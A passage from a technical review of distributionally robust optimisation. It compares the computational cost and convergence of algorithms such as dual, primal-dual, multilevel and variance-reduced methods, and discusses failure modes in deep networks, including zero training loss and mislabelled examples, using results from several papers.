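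The good results could have arisen either because the minibatch objective was close to the true one or because the two differed but had similar minimisers. Levy and colleagues estimated the minibatch objective for the trained models at various batch sizes, in most cases by averaging 50,000 random batches. The gap between the two objectives was large for small batches, much as the theory predicts, and it shrank as 1/b in every case except the chi-square constraint on the digits. So the objectives differed but had similar minimisers.

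They suggest that the gap may be nearly the same for all models, but did not test this. A nearly constant gap would explain the result, because the gradient bias is the gradient of the gap. If the minibatch objective is too low by 0.5 for every model, its gradient is exactly right. The gap does differ between the two models compared earlier. On pairs, it is 0.546 for the uneven model and zero for the steady one, and training prefers the wrong model. The bias is therefore most harmful when the candidate models differ in how unevenly their losses are spread across examples, which is also when the choice between ERM and a robust objective matters most.

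Mehta and colleagues had less success with small batches. They also trained linear classifiers on precomputed features, using 20,000 wildlife photographs from the iWildCam data set and batches of 64. Ordinary minibatch training did not converge to the minimum, even though their objectives were fairly mild, including CVaR at α = 0.5. They attribute this to both bias and variance, but the experiment does not separate the two. Their bound on the bias is too loose to show how much it contributed. For CVaR at this level the bound is 2M × (n − b)/n, which is 1.99M for a batch of 64 out of 20,000, more than the whole range of the losses.

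Part of the disagreement may come from different standards of success. Levy and colleagues counted a run as successful if it came within 2 percent of the best objective, whereas Mehta and colleagues tracked the remaining distance to the exact minimum, which eventually reveals even a low bias floor. The looser standard is probably adequate for most uses. In the digit and ImageNet experiments, minibatch training reached its best performance on new data before the training objective had converged.

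## Algorithms for minimising the robust objective and what they cost

An algorithm for the robust objective has to keep track of the model's parameters θ and of the worst-case weights, and the correct weights depend on all n losses. The available methods differ mainly in how they estimate the weights. Researchers compare them by counting gradient evaluations, where one evaluation means computing the loss and its gradient on one example. The question is how many evaluations it takes to bring the robust objective within ε of its minimum. ERM with random examples needs about 1/ε², whatever the size of the data set. (The lower figure of 1/ε given earlier holds only for strongly convex objectives.)

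The guarantees for convex losses assume that the losses lie in an interval of length M, that each example's gradient has norm at most G, and that θ stays in a bounded region. The operation counts below omit constant and logarithmic factors, and the numerical examples set M, G and the width of the region to 1. These counts are useful for comparing methods but do not predict the actual number of operations.

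### Using all the data in every step

The most direct method computes all n losses, finds the worst-case weights, averages the n gradients with those weights and moves θ a short distance in the opposite direction. For CVaR, finding the weights only requires sorting the losses, which takes time proportional to n log n. Sorting also works for the chi-square penalty. For the chi-square constraint, losses below a threshold η get zero weight, and as long as the adversary uses its whole radius, the right threshold satisfies

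average of max(z − η, 0)² = (1 + 2r) × (average of max(z − η, 0))²

Repeated halving finds the threshold η. For the losses 0, 1, 1 and 6 with r = 1, take the amount by which each loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The average of the squares of these amounts must be 3 times the square of their average. The ratio is 2.91 at η = 0.5 and 4 at η = 1, so the threshold lies between them. At η = 0.75 the ratio is 3.35, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.75, and further halving leads to the 0.558 found earlier. For a model with many parameters, this search takes little time compared with computing the gradients.

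The gradients are exact, so the only drawback is the amount of computation. The method takes about 1/ε² steps, because the objective can have kinks, and each step uses all n examples. With 1.2 million examples and ε = 0.01, it needs 12 billion evaluations, compared with 10,000 for ERM.

The computation is manageable on small data sets. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, found that full-batch gradient descent did quite well on a synthetic problem with 2,000 examples and 500 parameters. They also found that a commercial interior-point solver, a general-purpose program for convex problems, reached accurate solutions but scaled poorly with the number of examples and parameters.

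### Training the threshold and the multiplier

The dual method trains the extra numbers in the dual form along with θ. For CVaR the only one is the threshold η. Each step draws one random example and compares its loss with η:

- If the loss is above η, the step moves θ against 1/α times the example's gradient and raises η by 1/α − 1 small units.
- If the loss is below η, the step leaves θ alone and lowers η by one unit.

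At α = 0.01, η rises by 99 units or falls by 1, so it settles where one percent of the losses exceed it.

These steps are unbiased, and the computation they need does not depend on n. Levy and colleagues bound the number of evaluations by 1/(α²ε²). The bound has to allow for η being far too low, in which case nearly every example gets the multiplier 1/α and the mean square of the multiplier on the gradients approaches 1/α². Once η is at the right value, the mean square is 1/α. In their experiment on handwritten and typed digits, the dual method matched minibatch training for the smallest uncertainty sets, such as CVaR at α = 0.02, and fell further behind as α dropped towards 0.0002.

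The chi-square penalty also needs only η, and an example's relative weight is max(z − η, 0)/λ. With the chi-square constraint, the price λ becomes a parameter too. It is then called a multiplier, and training minimises

average of max(z − η, 0)² / (2λ) + λ × (r + ½) + η

over θ, η and λ. This function is convex when the losses are, so one might expect stochastic gradient descent to work. The trouble is the division by λ. For the four losses at r = 0.1, the best values are λ = 5.24 and η = −3.24. The example with loss 6 then has a relative weight of 1.763, and its slope with respect to λ is −0.95. If λ is a hundred times smaller and η is unchanged, the weight is 176 and the slope is about −15,500. A single step on that example would throw both θ and λ far off course.

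Small values of λ are hard to avoid because the best λ shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the losses. Namkoong and Duchi report that stochastic gradient descent failed on this dual in extensive simulations, which they left out of the paper. Variants that kept λ above a gradually decreasing lower bound also failed.

One can also minimise over λ exactly, which leaves

√(1 + 2r) × √(average of max(z − η, 0)²) + η

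This removes the division but puts the average under a square root, so the minibatch bias returns.

### A game between the model and the weights

Namkoong and Duchi instead store a weight for every training example and update the weights and the model in alternation. Such methods are called primal-dual. Write pᵢ for the actual weight on example i, which starts at 1/n. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw one example i with probability pᵢ.
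2. Move θ against that example's gradient, without any multiplier. The sampling has already taken the weights into account.
3. Estimate the losses on all n examples, using loss/pᵢ for the example drawn and 0 for the rest.
4. Raise the weights in proportion to these estimates, then move them to the nearest point of the uncertainty set.

The estimates in step 3 are crude but correct on average. With equal weights on the losses 0, 1, 1 and 6, the method draws the loss of 6 a quarter of the time and then estimates the losses as 0, 0, 0 and 24. The estimate becomes very noisy if some pᵢ is close to zero, so for the chi-square divergence Namkoong and Duchi keep every weight above a fixed fraction of 1/n.

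Because step 4 changes all n weights, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object in *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that each round takes time proportional to n. For the chi-square divergence, Namkoong and Duchi avoid this by keeping the weights in a balanced search tree whose nodes store partial sums, so an update takes time proportional to log n. With 720,000 examples, the tree has about 20 levels.

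The method needs about (1 + rn)/ε² evaluations. If r = 3/n, as in the theory of sampling error, that is about four times as many as ERM needs. If r is fixed at 0.1 and n is 1.2 million, it is about 120,000 times as many. The method is therefore much better suited to a radius that shrinks like 1/n than to a fixed one. On a corpus of 804,410 news articles, with r = 50/n, it quickly came within about 2 percent of the minimum, although full-batch descent eventually reached a lower loss.

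Levy and colleagues tested their own version with r = 1 and with CVaR. It was faster than minibatch training on the digits but much slower on ImageNet features. They explain the difference by noting that the factor n in the bound stands in for the sum of the squared losses, which is small when the model classifies nearly every example correctly. The trained models misclassified fewer than 100 of the digits, compared with more than 100,000 of the ImageNet photographs.

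Primal-dual training was also hard to tune. The best step size for the weights was 0.003 for CVaR on the digits and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the chi-square constraint on ImageNet. When that step size was too large, the method usually converged to a wrong answer instead of diverging, so the error was easy to miss. The method in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) also updates the model and the weights together, with momentum. Its bound on the size of a step includes a term for the distance between the current weights and the true worst-case ones.

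### Accepting the bias of minibatches

In plain minibatch training, the adversary reweights only the current batch of b examples. This method has no extra parameters and stores nothing between steps, but a guarantee requires a batch large enough to keep the bias below about ε/2.

For the chi-square constraint with radius r, the batch size b must be about (1 + r)/ε² to reach error ε. Training takes 1/ε² steps, so the total is about (1 + r)/ε⁴ evaluations. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps on batches of 20,000, or 200 million evaluations. With the chi-square penalty, the bias shrinks faster as the batch grows, so a batch of 1/(λε) is enough and the total is 1/(λε³). If the required batch is larger than the data set, the method is no better than full-batch descent.

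These totals assume that larger batches do not reduce the number of steps, but they can do so with Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries momentum from one step to the next. Averaging over ten times as many examples cuts the gradient's variance to a tenth, which permits a larger step size and fewer steps. Levy and colleagues show that the totals for CVaR and the chi-square penalty can fall to 1/(αε²) and 1/(λε²). This requires losses that are smooth in θ and, for CVaR, a bias that shrinks quickly with b.

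### Correcting small batches with occasional large ones

Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the low bias of a large batch while usually drawing a small one. Levy and colleagues adapted a version by Blanchet and Glynn. It starts from a smallest batch size b₀ and a highest level, and each step does the following:

1. Draw a level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on. The highest level gets all the remaining probability.
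2. Draw a batch of 2ᴶ × b₀ examples.
3. Compute the robust gradient on the whole batch, and separately on each of its two halves.
4. Subtract the average of the two half-batch gradients from the whole-batch gradient, and divide the difference by the probability of drawing J.
5. Add this correction to the robust gradient on the first b₀ examples.

On average, the difference in step 4 is the change in the minibatch gradient when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely each level occurs, so the average correction is the sum of these changes over all levels. Adding it to the small-batch gradient gives the average gradient of the largest batch.

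The same procedure works for the value of the objective, which can be checked using the earlier figures for the four losses at r = 0.1. The average penalty was 0 for single examples, 0.503 for pairs and 0.792 for batches of four. With b₀ = 1 and two levels, each level has probability 1/2, so the correction is equally likely to be twice the gain from singles to pairs or twice the gain from pairs to fours. Its average is 0.503 + 0.289 = 0.792, the same as the penalty for batches of four, although the method draws only three examples per step on average. With ten levels, it draws 11 on average and has the bias of a batch of 1,024.

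The reduced computation comes with more noise, because the correction from a rare large batch is multiplied by up to 512 in the ten-level case. For CVaR and the chi-square penalty, the noise stays limited because the corrections shrink at higher levels. Level J has a probability of about 2⁻ᴶ, the squared multiplier is 4ᴶ, and the squared correction is of order 2⁻ᴶ. The product is about the same at every level, so the total variance grows only with the number of levels. This gives the totals of 1/(αε²) and 1/(λε²) without assuming smoothness.

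With the chi-square constraint the corrections need not shrink, because tiny differences between losses can still change the weights greatly at any batch size.

### Searching for the multiplier in stages

To handle the constraint, Levy and colleagues return to the formula that writes it as a penalty with the best possible price:

constrained objective = smallest value over λ of: penalised objective + λr

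One approach trains θ and λ together, with multilevel gradients for both, and keeps λ between ε/(2r) and M/r. The lower limit prevents the blow-up near zero and adds at most ε/2 to the minimum. A single run over this range has a poor guarantee, of order 1/ε⁵, because the same step size and batch size must suit both very large and very small λ.

They therefore divide the range of λ into intervals, each ending at twice its starting value, and train separately on each. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the range runs from 0.005 to 1, and eight intervals cover it. They then estimate the objective for each run and keep the best. Halving λ roughly doubles the number of evaluations in a run, so the interval with the smallest λ accounts for about half the total. That total is r/ε³, which for these values is about a million evaluations, compared with 200 million for plain minibatches.

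Levy and colleagues point out that users seldom know which r they want. In that case, it often makes more sense to use the penalty and tune λ directly on held-out data, which avoids the search.

### How the costs compare

The table lists the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach accuracy ε. The counts hold for λ ≤ 1 and, where minibatches or the staged search are used for the constraint, r ≥ 1. ERM needs 1/ε² evaluations.

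| Method | CVaR at level α | Chi-square penalty λ | Chi-square constraint r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | n/ε² | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| Dual | 1/(α²ε²) | 1/(λ²ε²) | unstable |
| Primal-dual | n/ε² | – | (1 + rn)/ε² |
| Minibatch, worst case | 1/(αε⁴) | 1/(λε³) | r/ε⁴ |
| Multilevel | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | r/ε³, with staged search |
| Lower bound | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | r/ε² |

The lower bounds apply to any algorithm that learns about the data only through randomly drawn examples. For the chi-square penalty, Levy and colleagues construct a problem in which only a fraction λ of the examples are informative about the best θ. Finding that θ takes about 1/ε² informative examples, and therefore about 1/(λε²) random ones. For CVaR, they use two data distributions that differ slightly in how often a rare loss occurs. The best θ for one is poor for the other, so an algorithm must tell them apart, which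 takes at least about 1/(αε²) examples.

The multilevel method is therefore optimal for CVaR and the chi-square penalty, up to constant and logarithmic factors. At α = 0.01, it takes 100 times as much computation as ERM, and the dual method takes 10,000 times as much.

For the chi-square constraint, the number of evaluations the best method in the table needs exceeds the lower bound from Duchi and Namkoong's work on uniform performance by a factor of 1/ε. Levy and colleagues left the true rate as an open question in 2020, but noted that a different type of algorithm needs about r²d²/ε² evaluations for a model with d parameters, so r/ε³ could be optimal only when d is large.

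### Progress on the constraint since 2020

Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, give a method that needs about n/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² evaluations for CVaR, the chi-square constraint and other divergences. It solves a series of problems, each confined to a ball around the current θ that is small enough that no loss can change by more than about ε within it.

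At the centre of each ball, the method computes all n losses and the worst-case weights. It then takes random steps inside the ball, each of which needs little computation. For these steps it draws examples according to the worst-case weights and corrects each gradient by the ratio of the example's new weight to its old one. With a small entropy term to smooth the weights, this ratio stays moderate inside the ball, though it could be enormous over a larger region. Because an accelerated scheme chooses the centres, about 1/ε^(2/3) balls are enough. At ε = 0.01 that is about 22 passes over the data, compared with 10,000 for full-batch descent.

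This beats r/ε³ only if n is small enough. With r = 1, the limit is about 46,000 examples at ε = 0.01 and about 10 million at ε = 0.001. The gap in the table, which concerns methods whose complexity does not depend on n, seems to remain open. Carmon and Hausler still list r/ε³ as the best such rate, and a later comparison in *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) contains no better one.

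Zhang and colleagues also handle the constraint with steps whose computation does not depend on n, but for non-convex losses. They return to the dual form and keep λ above a floor λ₀, which changes the objective by at most 2λ₀r. For the chi-square divergence, their bound on the curvature in λ and η grows like 1/λ₀³. With r = 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, λ₀ is 0.005 and 1/λ₀³ is 8 million. After each step on θ, they move λ and η towards the corner of their permitted range where a linear approximation of the current objective is lowest.

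Their guarantee for the chi-square constraint is of order 1/ε¹¹. This is not directly comparable with r/ε³, because it only covers reaching a point where the gradient is no larger than ε, which for a non-convex loss may be far from the minimum. The main advance is a guarantee for the dual with non-convex losses that does not assume, as earlier work commonly did, that the best λ is bounded away from zero.

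### Measured running times

Levy and colleagues timed several of these methods on four processors in their experiment with linear classifiers on ImageNet. The table gives the time taken to come within 2 percent of the lowest training objective found in any run, for the chi-square penalty with λ = 0.4.

| Method | Minutes per pass over the data | Passes needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 120 | 7 | 850 |
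| Batches of 50 | 23 | 5 | 116 |
| Batches of 500 | 5.9 | 5 | 29 |
| Batches of 5,000 | 3.3 | 5 | 16.5 |
| Batches of 50,000 | 2.2 | 22 | 50 |
| Batches of 150,000 | 2.1 | 26 | 55 |
| Full batch | 2.1 | 180 | 380 |
| Multilevel, b₀ = 10 | 16 | not reached in 30 | – |

Batches of 5,000 were 23 times as fast as the full batch. They needed only 1/36 as many passes, but each pass took longer. The advantage was smaller on the 60,600 digits, where the batches took 4.4 minutes and the full batch took 37.

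Batches of 50, 500 and 5,000 all needed five passes, as the argument about acceleration predicts. The best step size grew in proportion to batch size, from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1. Beyond 5,000 it grew more slowly, and the extra examples were mostly wasted. Very small batches used few gradient evaluations but were slow, partly because the processors could not share the work efficiently and partly because every step has a fixed overhead. Batches of 10 took more than twice as long as the full batch, despite using far fewer gradient evaluations.

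The multilevel method, which has the best guarantee, did not come within 2 percent on either data set, even with 300 passes over the digits. In theory, it has the advantage of removing the bias for any data. But in these experiments the bias already did little harm, and the losses were smooth enough for accelerated minibatch training to have the same rate, so the multilevel corrections added noise without any benefit. The method might do better on data where the bias is severe, but Levy and colleagues conclude that it works less well in practice than a well-tuned minibatch method.

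### Reusing stored gradients

An algorithm that passes over the same data many times can store earlier gradients and use them to reduce the noise in new gradient estimates. This is called variance reduction, where "variance" refers to the gradient estimates, not the losses. Each step computes the gradients on a few examples, subtracts the gradients previously stored for those examples, and adds the difference to the average of all stored gradients. As θ converges, the stored gradients become accurate and the noise fades. For smooth, strongly convex objectives, the computation required then grows with log(1/ε) instead of a power of 1/ε, so each further digit of accuracy takes about the same amount of computation.

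Robust objectives complicate this because the weights also change with θ. Prospect, the algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, achieves the logarithmic rate for CVaR and related objectives with a divergence penalty. It has one step size to tune and converged up to three times as fast as stochastic gradient and primal-dual baselines.

DRAGO extends the logarithmic rate to a wider range of uncertainty sets and has a much better guarantee when the penalty is weak. It stores a loss, a weight and a gradient for every example. In each step, it uses fresh gradients from a random block of examples to correct the stored average gradient, then updates θ. It likewise corrects the stored losses and recomputes all n weights from them, which requires no new gradients. It then updates the next block of stored values, taking the blocks in a fixed order. To save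 memory, the algorithm can store recent values of θ instead of a full table of gradients and recompute the gradients it needs.

Mehta and colleagues tested DRAGO on CVaR with 8,000 short texts labelled by emotion. Within four seconds, the distance to the minimum fell to about a hundred-thousandth of its starting value. The remaining distance was 100 to 1,000 times larger with minibatch training in batches of 64 and with an earlier variance-reduced method.

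Such precision is seldom necessary for prediction. With 8,000 examples, the standard error of the average loss is about 1 percent of the standard deviation of the losses, far more than the optimisation error that DRAGO removes. Duchi and Namkoong likewise consider low-accuracy solutions sufficient for statistical tasks. DRAGO's guarantee requires convex losses, a penalty on the reweighting and a quadratic penalty on the parameters, although modified versions can omit one of the penalties. Its main experiments used data sets of at most 8,000 examples, so they do not show how DRAGO would compare with using batches of 5,000 on a data set the size of ImageNet.

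## What goes wrong in deep networks

DRAGO and most of the other algorithms in the previous section have guarantees only for convex losses, and most of their tests used linear classifiers. Deep networks have non-convex losses, and many can fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. Robust training can therefore fail in ways the convex theory does not predict.

### Steep slopes and unbounded noise

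With non-convex losses, the usual goal is a point where the gradient is no larger than ε. ERM with random examples reaches one in about 1/ε⁴ evaluations if the objective's gradient changes at a bounded rate (smoothness) and the gradient noise has bounded variance. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that robust training can violate both conditions even when the loss itself satisfies them.

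Their example has one parameter x and two equally likely losses, x² × (1 + 1/(x² + 1))² and x² × (1 − 1/(x² + 1))². For large x these are about x² + 2 and x² − 2. The slopes change at a bounded rate, and the loss variance never exceeds 4. With a chi-square penalty, the dual method trains a threshold η together with x and minimises

average of max(loss − η, 0)² / (2λ) + η + λ/2

If λ = 1 and η = 0, the objective squares a loss that is already quadratic, so it grows like x⁴. At x = 10 the two possible gradients are about 2,040 and 1,960. At x = 100 they are about 400 above and below an average of 2 million. With a step size of 0.02, a step from x = 1 moves x by only 0.07, but a step from x = 10 takes it to about −30, and the next step takes it past 1,000.

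The example depends on fixing η at a bad value, although Jin and colleagues describe the problem as a property of the robust objective. At x = 10, the best η gives the two examples relative weights of 2 and 0, and the gradient is only about 20. With η = 0, the weights are about 102 and 98, although relative weights should average 1. Training can still run into the problem because η starts at an arbitrary value and may lag behind its best value when the losses change quickly.

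The remedy relies on the fact that, for a loss with bounded slopes, the curvature and the noise of the dual are large only where its gradient is large. Each step of the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the average gradient on a minibatch, with respect to both θ and η.
2. Add it to a running average of past gradients, called momentum, which keeps 90 percent of its old value.
3. Move a fixed distance in the direction opposite to the running average.

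Because the step length is fixed, a steep region cannot move the parameters far in one step. But a very noisy gradient would also produce a full-length step, possibly in the wrong direction. The running average makes a step in the wrong direction less likely.

The method needs about 1/ε⁴ evaluations, the same power of ε as the best possible method for ordinary smooth non-convex problems. The extra computation is in the constant, which grows like 1/λ³ when λ is small, so halving λ can raise the bound eightfold. The guarantee covers the chi-square penalty but not the KL penalty, whose dual is exponential, or CVaR, whose dual has a kink. Jin and colleagues smooth out the kink for CVaR, and plain stochastic gradient descent then also has a 1/ε⁴ guarantee.

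They tested the method on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a chi-square penalty and batches of 128. On the task of predicting people's ages from photographs, the normalised method converged after 25 passes over the data, while plain stochastic gradient descent had not converged after 100. They also tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after making the class sizes unequal. The normalised method raised accuracy on the worst class from 44.8 to 49.8 percent and also improved accuracy on the other nine. Both methods minimised the same robust objective, so these results compare optimisation methods and don't show whether robust training beats ERM.

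Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, apply this kind of analysis to training that protects the privacy of individual examples. They reject plain descent on the model with ascent on the weights because it has no convergence guarantee in this setting without further structure. Their guarantee requires a bounded loss, which Jin and colleagues did not assume.

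### When every training loss is zero

Suppose a network is trained until the losses 0, 1, 1 and 6 all fall to zero. Every weighted average of four zeros is zero, so both the average loss and the robust objective are at their minimum. Many parameter settings of a large network fit the training data this well. The robust objective is the same for all of them, even though they can perform very differently on new data.

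Sagawa and colleagues found this problem with group DRO on three data sets:

- Waterbirds is the collection of bird photographs with 56 examples in its smallest group.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which the first sentence implies the second despite a negation word such as "never".

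They trained networks in three ways: with standard settings until the network fitted nearly every example, with a much stronger penalty on parameter size, and with early stopping. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Data set | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
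| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Under standard training, ERM and group DRO both reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the worst group's training examples, so the errors came from poor generalisation to new members of that group. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so fitting some groups better means fitting others worse. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM fitted the smallest groups poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7 percent. Group DRO kept it at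 97.5 percent, and most of that accuracy carried over to new photographs.

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that without strong regularisation (measures that limit how closely a model fits its training data), group DRO does no better than ERM. Their Waterbirds result, 76.9 percent for group DRO against 60.0 percent for ERM, is an exception that they do not explain. The regularisation penalty had to be 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and it did not help the language network they used for MultiNLI.

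Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√(group size) to each group's average loss before choosing the worst group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, but average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

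*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* reports a similar result for CVaR without group labels. With VGG16, CVaR training clearly beat ERM on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, but with ResNet-18 the two did about equally well. The paper suggests that ResNet-18 may have fitted every example, which would make both objectives zero.

### Why the weights may not affect the final model

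*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases the weights on the losses do not affect the final model. The result covers any method that repeatedly minimises a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights during training.

A linear model with three parameters and two training examples shows the reason. The inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and −1. The parameters (1 − c, −1 − c, c) fit both examples exactly for any c. Under the squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters, so training from zero can only reach parameters of the form (s, t, s + t). Of these, only (1, −1, 0) fits both examples. The example weights change the size of each multiple, so they affect the path and speed of training but not the final parameters.

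For linear regression, the proof needs only linearly independent inputs and a training error that goes to zero. To extend the result to neural networks, Zhai and colleagues assume that

- the network is fully connected and extremely wide, so that it behaves almost like a linear model during training;
- the weight on every example settles at a positive value;
- the learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely.

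The difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network then vanishes as the width grows. A weak penalty on the parameters does not help much, because if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions of a very wide network differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε.

Classification with the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) works differently, because the loss never reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameters still converges to the same limit however the training examples are weighted, as long as those weights settle at positive values. For wide networks, they prove only a weaker result, which requires a penalty on the parameters.

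An experiment tested the linear theory on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They still did with a penalty of strength 0.1. With a penalty of strength 10, they no longer converged to the same parameters, and the training loss no longer reached zero.

The paper's title is broader than its theorems. The theorems don't cover early stopping or strong penalties, the conditions under which group DRO helped in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. They also have a condition on positive weights, which a CVaR or clipped chi-square adversary can violate by continuing to give the easiest examples zero weight. Zhai and colleagues reply that benchmark studies of real applications found no significant gain over ERM even with early stopping.

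One suggested repair changes the loss function. Far from the decision boundary, the logistic loss falls exponentially with the margin (how far the example lies on the correct side), so doubling an example's weight has the same effect as reducing its margin by about 0.69. That reduction becomes negligible relative to the margin as margins grow. If the loss instead falls like 1/margin, doubling the weight has the same effect as halving the margin, however large it is. The weights then continue to matter, though the proof covers only linear classifiers.

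### Mislabelled examples

A high loss may come from a rare but valid case or from a wrong label. Suppose the example with a loss of 6, among the four, is mislabelled. At r = 1, a chi-square adversary puts 86 percent of the weight on that example, so each training step mostly fits the model to a wrong label.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. With 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-square training were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down. Their training and test losses fell steadily, which suggests that the optimiser was not the cause. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000, after which robust training became accurate and stable.

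The first test does not show that the removed examples were errors, because the procedure also removes valid examples that are difficult. The second test is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the labels in the cleaned data, and ERM's performance fell only slightly while that of both robust methods fell severely.

In each batch, DORO discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, computes the robust objective on the rest, and takes a gradient step. With ε = 0.25, it removes the loss of 6 from the four examples and leaves 0, 1 and 1. At r = 1, the adversary then gives all the weight to the two losses of 1, and the objective falls from 5.302 to 1.

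If the example with loss 6 is a genuine rare case, however, DORO has removed the example the user most wanted to protect. The objective would still be 1 if that loss rose to 60.

The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent. CivilComments is a collection of 269,038 online comments for detecting toxic language.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
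|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved every robust method, although the gain for chi-square on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, still well above ERM's 8.6.

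On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased to 0.005 and then fell, which illustrates the risk of discarding valid cases. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5 percent of the data are outliers. The smallest group makes up about 0.8 percent of the data, so if all the examples discarded at ε = 0.005 came from that group, DORO would ignore more than 60 percent of it.

Their theorem does not rule this out. It bounds the average loss of the worst group by the larger of two quantities, one of which is 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where α is the smallest group's share and σ² bounds the average squared loss. But the average loss of a group with share α cannot exceed σ/√α, so the theorem adds information only if ε is less than about α/9, which would be about 0.0009 for CelebA.

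The printed algorithm also rounds down the number of discarded examples, so with ε = 0.005 it discards nothing from any batch smaller than 200. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) raises the more basic objection that DORO has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

### Settings that depend on one another

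Changing the radius or the batch size of a robust method also changes how far an example can move the model. Suppose one example in a batch of b has a high loss and the rest have equal, lower losses. Until clipping starts, a chi-square adversary gives the high-loss example a relative weight of

1 + √(2r(b − 1))

In a batch of 64, this weight is 4.5 at r = 0.1 and 12.2 at r = 1, so raising the radius makes the example's contribution to the step 2.7 times as large. A learning rate that works at the smaller radius may be too high at the larger one. In a batch of 256, the weights are 8.1 and 23.6, but the average divides each example's contribution by 256 instead of 64. Changing the batch size also changes the minibatch bias, so it alters the objective as well as the noise.

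*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) gives an example of this sensitivity, in which an adversary changes the class proportions. Without measures to stabilise the gradients, the model's performance fell rapidly as the radius grew.

Theory is little help in choosing the radius. In the DORO experiments on CelebA, the best α was 0.25, although the smallest group's share was 0.8 percent. For chi-square, part of this gap comes from the formula that Zhai and colleagues used to convert α into a radius. At α = 0.25 it gives r = 4.5, which is enough to protect any group with a share of at least 10 percent, but not one as small as 0.8 percent.

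They also chose their final models by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data (examples kept aside for such choices). None of the strategies they tried for choosing models without group labels was satisfactory. A method that needs no group labels for training may therefore still need them for tuning.

### ALSO, an optimiser for standard training pipelines

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* argues that most robust methods fit poorly with how people train deep networks. Many use simple gradient steps, while the most successful deep-learning optimisers adapt the step size for each parameter. Some also compute the exact worst-case weights on the data from the start, when losses may be high only because training has just begun.

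The proposed alternative is ALSO (Adaptive Loss Scaling Optimizer), which assigns weights to groups or to single examples. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch and multiply each example's gradient by the current weight of its group.
2. Take twice the resulting average gradient and subtract the one from the previous step, which prevents overly sharp steps.
3. Pass the result to Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.
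4. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, and pull all the weights towards a reference weighting.

The fourth step comes from a KL penalty, whose coefficient λ sets the strength of the pull. The method has a 1/ε⁴ guarantee for smooth non-convex losses, but it needs about 1/ε² examples per batch.

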